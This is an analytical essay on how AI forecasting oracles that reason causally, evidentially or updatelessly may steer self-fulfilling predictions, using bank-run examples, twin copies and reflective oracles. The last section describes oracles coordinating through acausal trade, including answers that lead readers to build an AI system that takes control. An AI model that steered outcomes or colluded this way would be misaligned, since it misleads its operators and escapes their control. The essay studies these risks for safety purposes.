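In the twin case, if the newspaper tells one copy that its forecast is sealed, the copies no longer have the same input and might not agree. If the newspaper tells neither copy whether its forecast is sealed, each has to allow that its own may be the published one. A causal reasoner that thinks this as likely as not will give some weight to its possible influence on depositors, so it will still steer them a little.

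Swapping forecasts between two banks removes the difficulty. Suppose the banks have the same response function and each is assigned one copy of the program. The newspaper scores each copy on its own bank but shows that bank's depositors the other copy's forecast. Both copies can know all this and still have the same information, and neither can affect the run its score depends on. The simpler envelope story works just as well if the sealed copy knows that it is sealed and is still sure that its twin reports the same number.

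### Where non-causal dependence comes from

Exact copies of a predictor are the clearest source of non-causal dependence. People rarely have exact copies, but software often does, since a company can run thousands of instances of one program. Hudson and Treutlein also count future instances of an oracle and other models that resemble it. In their view, the world can depend on a prediction only causally or non-causally, so a predictor that took neither kind of dependence into account would ignore all consequences of its answers.

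Copies can change how much a causal reasoner steers, even when it publishes its forecasts. Suppose ten newspapers use the same program and depositors respond to the average of the ten forecasts. A causal reasoner counts only its own tenth of the influence, while an evidential one counts all of it. In the earlier example, 70% is the only fixed point, and the chance of a run rises by a quarter of a point for each point added to the forecast. Ten evidential forecasters would each announce 80%, as a single newspaper would, but ten causal ones would settle at about 70.7%.

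Oracles at different organisations may be similar without being identical. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Even if an oracle predicts as though nobody will see its answer, its prediction still takes into account that people will see the other oracle's answer. If the two systems learned from much the same data, each answer is also evidence about the other.

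*Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent might treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control", with control dropping off sharply as the correlation weakens, but leaves open how this would work. For an evidential reasoner, one can at least calculate how strong the correlation must be. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand. In the twin case with two possible reports, sealing 100% is better only if the other system agrees at least 57% of the time, which is a stronger requirement than Newcomb's but still far from identity.

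A newspaper can also create a twin by asking the program the same question twice. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to do this often, perhaps in different words, because operators will want answers to all their questions. If the newspaper seals Monday's answer and publishes Tuesday's, and the program has no memory and no new data, the two answers are as closely linked as those of two copies. If the newspaper instead publishes Monday's answer and the program can read it on Tuesday, Tuesday's answer is no longer evidence about Monday's, so an evidential reasoner has nothing to gain by exaggerating Tuesday's answer.

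Someone may also have modelled the predictor. A large depositor could get hold of the newspaper's program, run it overnight and withdraw her money before the paper comes out. The published forecast then comes too late to affect her, just as your choice comes too late to affect the boxes. She might not need the program if she had studied enough of its past forecasts to guess the next one.

Programmers have built test environments that work like this. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that create and store an untrained copy of the agent being tested. In one example, the environment uses the copy at every step to work out how the agent would act with the same history but all rewards set to zero. The paper remarks that formalizing Newcomb's problem in such environments makes it clear that the best strategy is to take one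 box. But this conclusion depends on ranking whole agents by how much they collect, a standard of rationality that causal decision theorists reject.

Finally, the answer to a question may depend on what the predictor will say later. Suppose the newspaper asks its program how many banks will fail next year, and bank supervisors will consult the same program all year. To answer well, the program has to predict its own later answers. If it runs a complete copy of itself to do this, and that copy does the same, the computation never ends. *Embedded Agency* describes the same infinite loop for two agents that each run the other to predict what it will do.

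Hudson and Treutlein discuss an oracle that models the system it runs on but doesn't recognise that system as itself. If it is sophisticated enough, it may find a fixed point, a forecast consistent with the whole chain of copies. Such an oracle looks for a consistent answer without comparing the outcomes that different answers would bring, so it need not be steering. However, nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would find.

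### Who steers in each case

| | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public case | Steers | Steers | Steers |
| Twin case | Doesn't steer | Steers | Steers |

Hudson and Treutlein's description of causal oracles supports the entry for CDT in the public case. For the twin case, Oesterheld and colleagues support the entries for CDT and EDT, though in more abstract terms. They consider a predictor that believes its report causally affects its score but has only a non-causal link to the chance of the outcome, and they say evidential reasoning would then lead to the performatively optimal forecast. The other three entries follow from the definitions. For example, an updateless reasoner in the twin case chooses one policy for both copies, so if that policy is to report 100%, depositors will read "100%".

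An evidential program would push the bank towards a run in both cases. A causal decision theorist might object that the sealed evidential forecaster influences nothing and only picks the report that would be the best news about its twin. That is true of the sealed copy alone, but the twin reasons in the same way, and its forecast does move depositors.

The entry for EDT in the twin case can be challenged with Eells's argument that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires gains no further evidence from her choice. Other philosophers have used models of step-by-step deliberation to attack this defence of EDT, but Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it succeeds for some rational ways of deliberating. If his proposal, which he calls modest, applied to forecasting programs, an evidential predictor might learn enough about its twin by introspection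 to stop steering before it reported anything. But the defence is harder to sustain for exact copies. A program's twin shares its beliefs, its desires and every later step of its reasoning, so the program's report remains evidence about the twin until the program settles on one.

### Does a deterministic program have any options?

One might object that none of this makes sense for a deterministic program, which can produce only one number from its data. If that number is 90%, it is impossible for the program to report 100%, so a decision theory has no alternatives to compare.

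A deterministic predictor can still have options, even though only one output will occur. Taken at face value, the argument that determinism rules out choice would also apply to a chess program, which chooses its move by examining others that it will never play. That comparison is part of the process that determines the output, so it can't be left out on the grounds that the output was already determined. Until the predictor has finished, every report it is still comparing is an option in the sense that matters for its choice.

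The objection does show that it is hard to say what would follow from reports the program doesn't make. An evidential reasoner needs the probability of a run given each possible report. If it is certain that it will report 90%, then reporting 100% has probability zero, and conditioning on that report means dividing by zero.

*Embedded Agency* shows how badly this can go, using an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and takes the $5 if it finds one. If it does, it doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true in the logician's sense, in which any "if" with a false first part counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can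 prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. A forecasting program built along these lines might prove that reporting 10% would earn it a terrible score, and report 90% only because of that proof.

The program can avoid this problem in the public case. The response function f describes how depositors would respond to any forecast, including those the program will never make, just as a bridge has a breaking load even if nobody ever puts that much weight on it. The program can therefore calculate S(p, f(p)) for every p without imagining how it came to report p.

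In the twin case it can't avoid imagining that. Suppose the program reports 90%, and now imagine that the sealed copy reports 100%. This could be because of a stray fault in the machine running the sealed copy, in which case the twin still announces 90%. Or it could be because the program itself gives a different answer for this data, in which case the twin also announces 100%. A causal reasoner evaluates its options in the first way and an updateless reasoner in the second. An evidential reasoner also ends up with the second as long as it considers a fault much less likely than a different answer. Determinism therefore doesn't make the theories agree, because they differ on which impossibility to imagine.

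Experiments would not settle the matter either. *Embedded Agency* discusses agents that occasionally act at random to learn what their other options lead to, and warns that an unpredictable act may have different consequences from the same act done routinely. In the twin case, for example, if the sealed copy sometimes reported a random number while its twin carried on as normal, the records would show no connection between sealed reports and bank runs. If both copies drew their random numbers from the same source, the records would show that the chance of a run varies with the sealed report exactly as f describes.

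## What would a causal reasoner predict?

In the twin case, the sealed copy can't affect the bank, so a causal reasoner treats its twin's announcement as a settled fact that it doesn't know. Suppose it is sure that the twin announced 50%. The chance of a run is then f(0.5), or 47.6%. Nothing it reports can change that, so under a strictly proper rule its best report is 47.6%.

If the predictor is unsure what the twin announced, it does best by reporting the expected value of f over everything the twin might have said, because the expected score of any report is linear in the true probability. If it thinks the twin is equally likely to have said 10% or 90%, it reports 50%, because f maps each of those numbers to itself. If it spreads its belief evenly from 0% to 100%, it reports 48.85%.

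But the twin is running the same program on the same data. Once the predictor concludes that its best report is 47.6%, it has reason to think the twin reached 47.6% too. In that case the chance of a run is 44.6%, so both should report 44.6%.

| Revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 72.1% |
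| 10 | 11.6% | 82.7% |
| Limit | 10% | 90% |

A newspaper that published each forecast and corrected it the next time would go through the same sequence of numbers, as would some training procedures. The causal reasoner works through the sequence while deliberating, before it reports anything.

The forecast of 60% is also consistent, since a predictor that was sure its twin had said 60% would say 60% itself. But the slope of f there is 1.225, so each revision multiplies a small distance from 60% by about 1.225. A predictor that starts at 59% moves to 58.8%, then 58.5%, and keeps falling. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so revisions near those forecasts shrink the distance to them. A predictor that is initially unsure whether its twin said 10% or 90% ends at 90% only if it starts out more than 62.5% confident that the twin said 90%, because only then is its first report above 60%.

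The predictor might also run out of computation before it finishes revising its prediction. Hudson and Treutlein describe two oracles that each predict in light of the other's answer, and they expect the search to continue until it reaches a fixed point or uses up the available computation. If both copies in the twin case stop after three revisions, they report 41.0% when the true chance is 36.7%, an error caused by stopping early rather than by trying to get a higher score.

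### Ratifiable forecasts

Philosophers had a term, "ratifiable", for the forecasts at which the revisions stop. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to think it gave the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to deal with such cases without leaving his own framework. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes Jeffrey's 1983 advice to choose what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". In the causal version, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best by causal reasoning once you are sure you will do it.

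In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only choice that passes this test. If you are sure you will take one box, you are also nearly sure that the million is there, and taking both would get you $1,000 more.

The same test applies to a sealed forecast p*. If the predictor is sure that it will report p*, it is sure that its twin announced p*, so it puts the chance of a run at f(p*). The forecast is ratifiable if no other report scores higher against that chance, which means that p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all reports p. This is also the definition of a performatively stable forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, the bank example therefore has three ratifiable forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Ratifiability settles Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't determine which of these three forecasts the predictor should report.

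The same forecasts are also Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose the forecaster chooses p and receives S(p, q), while a second player, representing the depositors, chooses the chance q and receives −(q − f(p))². The forecaster does best by choosing p = q and the second player by choosing q = f(p), so their choices form an equilibrium exactly when p = q = f(p).

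The two copies can also play each other if the newspaper swaps their forecasts, so that each bank's depositors read the forecast made for the other bank. If the copies report a and b, an equilibrium requires a = f(b) and b = f(a). When depositors do the opposite of what they read, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the copies can report different numbers, such as 30% and 70%, and each be right about its own bank. But identical programs with identical information give the same report, so the only equilibrium they can reach is 50%.

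All this depends on the forecast being sealed. If it is public, a causal reasoner that is sure it will announce 90% still sees that announcing 100% would raise the chance of a run and earn a higher score. So 90% is stable but not ratifiable, and the highest-scoring forecast, 100%, is ratifiable even though it is false.

### Must a causal reasoner keep revising?

CDT's basic rule doesn't require the predictor to keep deliberating once it has found the best report given its belief about the twin. The case for continuing comes largely from Skyrms (1990), in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, who models deliberation as a process that feeds on its own results. As Huttegger describes it, an agent's leaning towards an act is evidence about the state of the world. This evidence changes how good each act looks, which in turn changes how the agent leans. Skyrms has the agent move gradually towards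 whatever currently looks better.

For the bank, the size of the steps doesn't affect where the forecast ends up. Between 10% and 60% the curve of f lies below the diagonal, so every revision lowers the forecast, and between 60% and 90% every revision raises it. Step size does matter when forecasts are perfectly self-negating, with f(p) = 1 − p. Full revisions from 30% never settle, but if the predictor moves only a quarter of the way each time, the forecast goes to 40%, 45%, 47.5% and on towards 50%.

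Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the end point of deliberation. Halpern reports that Skyrms thought ratifiable acts appropriate in some situations but not others, while William Harper seemed to think them always appropriate. Rabinowicz once held that the stability of a choice gave the agent some reason to make it, but later concluded that it gave none. Huttegger recounts James Joyce's opposing argument that a fully rational decision must draw on all available information, including what the agent learns by deliberating. Huttegger adds that this demand applies to idealised agents, because real deliberation uses up resources.

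Joyce's argument is particularly strong for a forecaster. A forecast of 47.6% rests on the belief that the twin said 50%, which the predictor has every reason to think is false. That faulty belief is reason enough to continue deliberating, even if stability isn't valuable in itself and a person might sensibly do something she will regret.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, goes further and requires a rational agent to end deliberation in equilibrium, a state in which further deliberation by its own rules wouldn't change its mind. He cites a result from Skyrms that connects such equilibria with Nash equilibria. The result assumes that the players start with the same beliefs, know one another's rules for revising them, and see no correlation between their choices. Twins violate the last condition, so the result doesn't cover them, but for a causal reasoner the match between the two kinds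 of equilibrium follows directly from their definitions.

Arntzenius also considers cases with several equilibria. If one takes the process literally, the agent's starting beliefs and exact rule for revising them determine which equilibrium it reaches, and that equilibrium may have lower utility than another. He finds this unfortunate for an ideally rational agent, so he adds the condition that no other equilibrium should have higher utility. The condition looks harmless for a person choosing among acts, but it requires a predictor whose utility is its score to pick whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best.

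### When no forecast is stable

In the earlier example, a government guarantee cuts the chance of a run from 70% to 5% if the newspaper announces a chance of 50% or more. A causal reasoner that thinks its twin announced 5% will report 70%. It then realises that the twin would have said 70% too, which triggers the guarantee, so it goes back to 5% and never finds a ratifiable forecast.

Arntzenius discusses a human version of this predicament, adapted from an example by Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to press it, but not if he would die too. He thinks it 99% likely that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9, while not pressing is worth 0. But pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. Once he is sure that he will press, he raises the probability that he is one to 90%, and the expected value of pressing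 falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. So he changes his mind, which reassures him that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks good again.

Arntzenius solves this by letting Johnny stop in between. As Johnny grows more confident that he will press the button, pressing becomes less attractive, and at roughly 10% confidence the two options look equally good. Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a resting point as long as small changes in the agent's beliefs lead to small changes in the revised beliefs. Arntzenius acknowledges that a reward with a sharp threshold could break this condition, but argues that the laws of physics are continuous and that no physical system could implement such a threshold exactly.

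That argument helps less than it seems to. Suppose the guarantee is phased in continuously but very quickly, so that the chance of a run drops in a straight line from 70% to 5% as the forecast rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. A fixed point now exists at about 49.96%, but a forecast that missed it by 0.05 percentage points would be wrong by about 16 percentage points, so a predictor could hardly use it.

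Randomising works better. Arntzenius treats a mixed decision as a state of partial confidence about what one will do, rather than as a lottery, because people rarely have a chance device to make the choice for them. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal calculates expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers an alternative of Joyce's. A forecasting program can avoid some of this dispute because it can have a random number generator.

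Suppose that forecasts must be whole percentages, that each copy draws its own random numbers, and that the program reports 49% with probability 0.685 and 50% otherwise. From the sealed copy's point of view, the chance of a run is 0.685 × 70% + 0.315 × 5%, or about 49.5%. This is halfway between the two reports, so under the quadratic rule they score equally well. Every other whole percentage scores worse, so the predictor has no reason to change what it does.

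This result depends on rounding. If the program could report 49.5%, that would be the single best report for both it and its twin. The published forecast would then always be below 50%, and the chance of a run would be 70%. The arrangement also doesn't help depositors much, because the chance of a run is 70% when they read 49% and 5% when they read 50%, even though the sealed forecasts are right on average.

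### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to solve the more general problem of programs that try to predict one another. "Oracle" here has its older meaning from the theory of computation, a black box that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. A reflective oracle takes a description of a program and a probability, and outputs whether the program's probability of returning 1 is higher than the given probability. The program may consult the same oracle. If the two probabilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

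The hard case is a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 more than half the time, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, making the answer false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

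They then use the oracle to build causal decision makers. An agent choosing between two acts scales its utilities to lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program whose probability of returning 1 is ½ plus half the amount by which the second act's expected utility exceeds the first's. It then asks the oracle whether that probability is above ½, and takes the second act if the answer is yes. The agent never has to simulate other agents that are simulating it, so the infinite loop doesn't arise. When several such agents interact, they always play a Nash equilibrium.

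Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two copies can report only 10% or 90%, and the newspaper swaps their forecasts between two banks like the one in the example. Each copy expects 0.82 if the reports agree and −0.46 if they don't. One reflective oracle has both copies report 10%, another has both report 90%, and a third has each copy pick one of the two at random. The theorem guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, but which one the copies make depends on the oracle.

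A follow-up paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A computer could produce a series of guesses at each of the oracle's answers that eventually settles on the right one, though there might be no way to tell when it had settled. The paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. Two copies run by one newspaper might be designed to share an oracle, but systems built by rival companies would have no obvious way to agree on one.

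### How safe is a predictor like this?

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a predictor could be safer if it held the outcome's probability fixed while looking for its best report, and then repeated the process. Its forecasts would be honest, and it wouldn't choose among fixed points to serve any goal. A sealed causal reasoner works this way. If the bank's fixed points were 30%, 60% and 90%, with the rest of the formula unchanged, a predictor that compared self-fulfilling forecasts by their quadratic score would choose 90%, which scores 0.82, over 30%, which scores 0.58. A causal reasoner that starts at 50% would drift down to 30% and stay there, because it calculates as if no report it made could raise the probability to 90%.

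This advantage disappears if the designers adopt Arntzenius's extra condition, because the predictor then goes back to predicting 90%. So the safety claim depends on the version of the theory that he found unattractive, in which an agent may settle for a worse equilibrium because of where it started.

It also makes the bank's survival depend on the predictor's prior. The completely ignorant predictor that first reports 48.85% ends at 10%, and the bank will probably survive. But if depositors were slightly more nervous, so that the unstable fixed point lay at 40% instead of 60%, the same predictor would first report 51.15% and then climb to 90%, even though nobody had aimed for a bank run. An operator who knew f could choose a prior that led to the better outcome, but that would require the same knowledge and the same judgement about which outcomes are good as choosing a scoring rule to do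 so. An operator who didn't know f couldn't be sure that any starting point would lead to the better outcome, because the unstable fixed point might lie just below it.

*Predicting perverse donors* (Armstrong 2019) argues that there is no general limit to how bad the result could be. Suppose a donor has written your cause a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks you to predict the amount before handing it over. Whatever you predict, the donor replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and your cause gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to your prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. These results are the same whether the donor adjusts the amount by £100 or by a penny, and whatever the first cheque was for.

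A causal reasoner in the twin case would reach its final forecast one pound at a time. If it began at £1,000,000, it would revise its forecast a million times, and each forecast before the last would be wrong by only £1. A very weak tendency to react to forecasts can therefore move a self-fulfilling forecast any distance from what would have happened without a forecast, as long as nothing stops the revisions along the way.

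Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this, and that in practice self-fulfilling predictions mostly tip situations that were already finely balanced. He worries more about predictions that change what people try to do. If an AI system predicts that a profitable company will make no profit next year, the owner may conclude that it has foreseen a disaster and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If it predicts a profit of ten times what the company is worth, the owner may stake everything on the one risky project that could produce it. In his most exotic example, the predicted profit is a number whose digits spell out an abbreviation of "superintelligence". The owner reads this as a suggestion and builds one, which then produces exactly that profit. Armstrong notes that the predictor needn't have intended any of this, since it might only have calculated that the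 number would come true.

A causal reasoner that starts from ordinary beliefs and revises them in small steps would normally stop at the first stable forecast, well short of exotic ones. This gives some protection when forecasts lie along a line, as probabilities of a bank run do. It gives much less when the answer is a page of text, because no obvious order separates ordinary answers from exotic ones.

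A causal reasoner offers no protection in the public case, because it announces 100% like any other predictor that maximises its score. Its better behaviour in the twin case depends on its being sure that nobody will read its forecast in time. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its own forecast is the published one, and the newspaper scores both copies by the quadratic rule. If it starts near 90%, it revises its forecast past the honest one and up to 100%. If it starts near 10%, it stops revising at about 4.5%, when the true chance is 8.4%. Hudson and Treutlein's "lonely" variant of CDT would also ignore the predictor's influence on other agents, which would remove the causal incentive that remains here.

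## What would evidential and updateless reasoners predict?

In the twin case, a causal reasoner's report depends on what it thinks its twin announced, and its best evidence about that is the report it is about to make. An evidential reasoner avoids this circularity by assuming, for each number p it could seal, that its twin announced p too. The chance of a run is then f(p), and the expected score is S(p, f(p)). A predictor in the public case maximises the same quantity, so the evidential reasoner seals the number it would have published, which is 100% under the quadratic rule and about 97.3% under the logarithmic rule. Its earlier beliefs about its twin don't affect this result, whereas a causal reasoner ends up at 10% or 90% depending on its earlier beliefs.

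An evidential reasoner also has an answer when no forecast is stable. In the example of the government guarantee, which takes effect when the newspaper announces 50% or more, a causal reasoner switches back and forth between 5% and 70%. An evidential reasoner compares expected scores. A report of 50% earns 0.5 under the quadratic rule whether or not there is a run. Every other report earns less, because a lower forecast comes with a 70% chance of a run and a higher one with a 5% chance. For example, 49% earns 0.492 and 51% earns 0.482. So the reasoner reports 50%, knowing that its twin has triggered the guarantee and that the true chance is 5%, which makes its own forecast 45 percentage points too high.

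An evidential reasoner exaggerates more the more closely it expects the published forecast to match its own. In the example where 70% is the only fixed point and the chance of a run moves by a quarter of a point for each point of the forecast, a reasoner with an exact twin seals a forecast of 80%. Suppose instead it thinks there is a 50% chance that depositors read its twin's forecast and a 50% chance that they read an unrelated system's forecast of 70%. Its best report falls to 73.3%. If the chance that they read its twin's forecast is 10%, the best report is 70.5%. The error bounds that Oesterheld and colleagues prove for public forecasts also cover these cases, because they depend only on how the expert's beliefs vary with its report. The bounds shrink in proportion as the link between the two forecasts weakens.

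### Reports it is sure not to make

To compare reports in this way, the evidential reasoner has to condition on reports it is sure it won't make, which means dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to give every report at least a small probability. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but they depend on how the reasoner thinks an unlikely report would come about.

Suppose again that the program can report only 90% or 100%, and that it is 99.9% sure it will report 90%. There is a 0.1% chance that it reports 100%, either because it reaches a different conclusion, which the twin would reach too, or because of a fault in the sealed machine alone. Sealing 100% scores 0.892 in the first case and 0.800 in the second, while sealing 90% scores 0.820. So 100% is the better report as long as faults account for less than about 78% of that 0.1%. What happens to the bank may then depend on the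 ratio between two probabilities that the program considers negligible.

A designer could take advantage of this by giving each copy an independent source of random errors. Once the program was nearly sure what it would conclude, almost all the remaining probability of a different report would come from those errors, and an error in the sealed copy is no evidence about the twin. The evidential reasoner would then evaluate its options much as a causal one does. For example, if it was sure that its twin had announced 100%, it would want to seal 94.6%, and it would keep revising from there until it reached a fixed point. The drawback is that some of its forecasts would be random numbers.

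Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, distinguishes two readings of the response function. On one, f(p) is the probability of the event given that the oracle's answer is p, so the answer is evidence about whatever produced it. On the other, f(p) is the probability of the event if something outside sets the answer to p, so the answer no longer depends on its usual causes. Heitzig notes that the two readings differ only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports, and coincide if it merely evaluates hypothetical reports that someone gives it. An evidential predictor therefore needs some model of itself to steer in the twin case. A program that took "the envelope contains 100%" as a bare assumption, with no view about how the number got there, would infer nothing from it about the twin.

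Some designers build the second reading into their rules. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) allows a prediction to be released only if the predictor would still make it after accounting for the causal effect of releasing it. In the public case, the bank's forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% meet this condition, but 100% does not. A sealed forecast of 100% also fails. Because sealing it has no causal effect, it would meet the condition only if the predictor believed that a run was certain, and no announcement by the twin raises the chance above 94.6%.

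Even a predictor with a clear model of itself may hold false beliefs about the reports it doesn't make. Heitzig lists how to estimate the response function for such reports as an open question, since only the report actually made can be compared with an outcome. A program that always seals 10% might wrongly believe that sealing 100% would go with a 50% chance of a run, and its records would contain no evidence to correct that belief. If it instead overrated the benefits of a report, it would at least try that report and discover the mistake.

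### Does self-knowledge remove the correlation?

Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT bears on whether an evidential predictor would steer in the twin case. In the example behind the name, smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence that you have the gene, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, although abstaining can't change your genes. The defence is that the gene can make you smoke only by making you want to, so once you notice that desire, the "tickle", smoking is no further evidence that you have the gene. EDT then lets you smoke, as CDT does.

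The defence could work well for two programs that merely resemble each other. Suppose one company built both from the same data, and both lean towards high forecasts. A sealed program that has noticed its own leaning already has good evidence about what the other one published. Suppose also that each program can report either 90% or 100%, and that the sealed program would still see a 50% chance that the other announced 100% if it reported 90% itself. Reporting 100% would then be the better choice only if it raised that chance to at least 62%. If introspection has already provided most of the evidence, the final report may not raise the estimate that much, and the program would report 90%.

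With exact twins, the correlation lasts until the program settles on a report. The sealed copy may notice that it leans towards 90%, reflect on this, and settle on 100%, but its twin would have done the same. So the defence can weaken the correlation at each stage of deliberation without removing it while the choice is still open.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT where it disagrees with CDT, and holds that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is rational. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) notes that Ahmed has constructed cases where CDT, unlike EDT, leads to choices that are inconsistent over time. An evidential predictor might be about as safe as a causal one if Eells is right about forecasting programs, but if Ahmed is right, it steers outcomes, and doing so is rational by the standard of its score.

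*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues at Google, also favours evidential reasoning. It studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything they will perceive, so an agent's actions can be evidence about its surroundings. Two identical agents of this kind would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. Such an agent doesn't need to be told that it has a twin. If it gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, it will favour worlds that contain programs like itself, because a description of two similar programs can be shorter than a description of two different ones. The paper proves that an idealised prior of this kind always assigns some correlation between the agent's behaviour and its environment.

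They also prove that their agents converge on a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's behaviour is the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. The proof assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true one. They define a stronger equilibrium in which agents respond to the similarities that actually exist, but the proof covers only the subjective one. An evidential predictor could therefore keep responding to a twin that doesn't exist, as long as its beliefs fit the reports it makes.

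*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the opposite view, while noting that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. Neal argues that Newcomb problems are feasible in practice if the predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, and that taking both is rational in these cases. He extends this verdict to the prisoner's dilemma and voting. A sealed copy that followed his advice would treat the twin's announcement as already fixed and report the chance that the announcement produced, even though programs that seal 100% score higher.

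This dispute matters in practice to anyone who builds predictors. A person can usually leave the choice between CDT and EDT unsettled, because the two rarely differ on everyday decisions. They do differ when a company runs a thousand copies of one forecasting program, and the program will follow one or the other even if nobody has considered which.

### Can separate oracles coordinate?

Operators score a counterfactual oracle only when they have hidden its answer until the outcome was known. Since nobody reads the answer on those occasions, the oracle seems to have no reason to influence anyone. Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2019 forum post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, that two such oracles do have a reason if they reason evidentially or updatelessly. When the operators hide one oracle's answer, people may still be reading the other's. Each oracle can therefore use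 its answer to make the world easier for the other to predict, and expect the other to do the same. In this kind of exchange, called "acausal trade", neither side communicates with the other or affects what it does, and each relies on the other to reason in the same way.

In a constructed example of how it could work, two counterfactual oracles each forecast the probability of a run on a different bank. Each bank has a 50% chance of a run, but a run on either bank becomes certain if that bank's depositors read a forecast of exactly 97% for the other. The table gives one oracle's expected quadratic score when its own forecast is hidden, ignoring the rare occasions when both forecasts are hidden.

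| | Other oracle announces 50% | Other oracle announces 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Report 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Report 97% | 0.058 | 0.998 |
| Report 100% | 0 | 1.000 |

A causal reasoner never gains by reporting 97%. Its best report is 50% if the other oracle announced 50%, and 100% if the other announced 97%. Two causal oracles with the same program would settle on 50%, because once both moved to 100% the forecasts would no longer frighten anyone. Two evidential oracles would both report 97% and earn 0.998. Depositors would read those forecasts unless they were hidden, and both banks would almost always fail. Each oracle's forecast would be off by three percentage points. Armstrong expects the loss of accuracy to be small in general, since an oracle could carry out its side of the bargain by changing only the least significant part of its answer.

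The two oracles don't need to be identical. If the choice is between reporting 50% and reporting 97%, then 97% has the higher expected score as long as the other oracle is at least about 47% likely to report 97% too. But they would need to settle on the same signal, and programs written by different companies might have trouble agreeing on 97% when many other numbers would work as well. In Armstrong's more drastic version, each oracle's message would lead its readers to build an AI system that takes control and gives the other oracle the highest possible reward. He adds a variant in which many oracles that can give only very short answers each contribute a piece. He thinks his earlier proposal for blocking acausal trade would fail here, because the system that the oracles help to create could probably see what each of them had done.

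Armstrong says that whether such oracles would coordinate depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the details of the setup, including any security precautions. Causal reasoning prevents the bargain in the table, but it isn't enough to protect the banks if the example changes slightly. Suppose a published 97% makes a run on the other bank 97% likely instead of certain. A causal oracle that expects the other to announce 97% will now report 97% itself, because that is the true chance. The banks still fail, even though both oracles are accurate and neither is trying to help the other.

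A commenter on the post describes two oracles, one predicting stock prices and the other crop yields, that fail in this way without optimising anything. Each simulates a world where it is absent but the other still operates. Their answers might encode the same dangerous AI system, which would then manipulate both markets and farms so that prices and yields matched the predictions. Each oracle would have correctly described what would happen if it were switched off. The commenter concludes that neither causal reasoning nor caring only about the present prediction would prevent this.

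As a remedy, the same commenter suggested that each oracle predict what would happen if its algorithm gave no answer. In that imagined world the other oracle is alone and therefore as safe as a single counterfactual oracle, and the argument extends step by step to any number of oracles. A critic in the discussion objected that an oracle can't tell that it is alone from the other's silence, and that the person asking the question would have to describe the other oracle to convey this. The commenter replied that the oracle could search its simulated world for every process with the same logical structure as itself and delete the output. He compared this to a simulation that changes the millionth digit of pi to 7 whenever anyone computes it, so even the mathematics books in that world contain a 7 there.

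This remedy gives the right result in the two-bank example. With both forecasts deleted, each bank has a 50% chance of a run, and each oracle reports 50%. But the commenter concedes that what counts as a computation may be hard to specify formally. The search might miss a rival's oracle that is built differently. If the search is too broad, it might delete the work of human analysts who reason similarly, and the forecast would then describe a world that doesn't exist.

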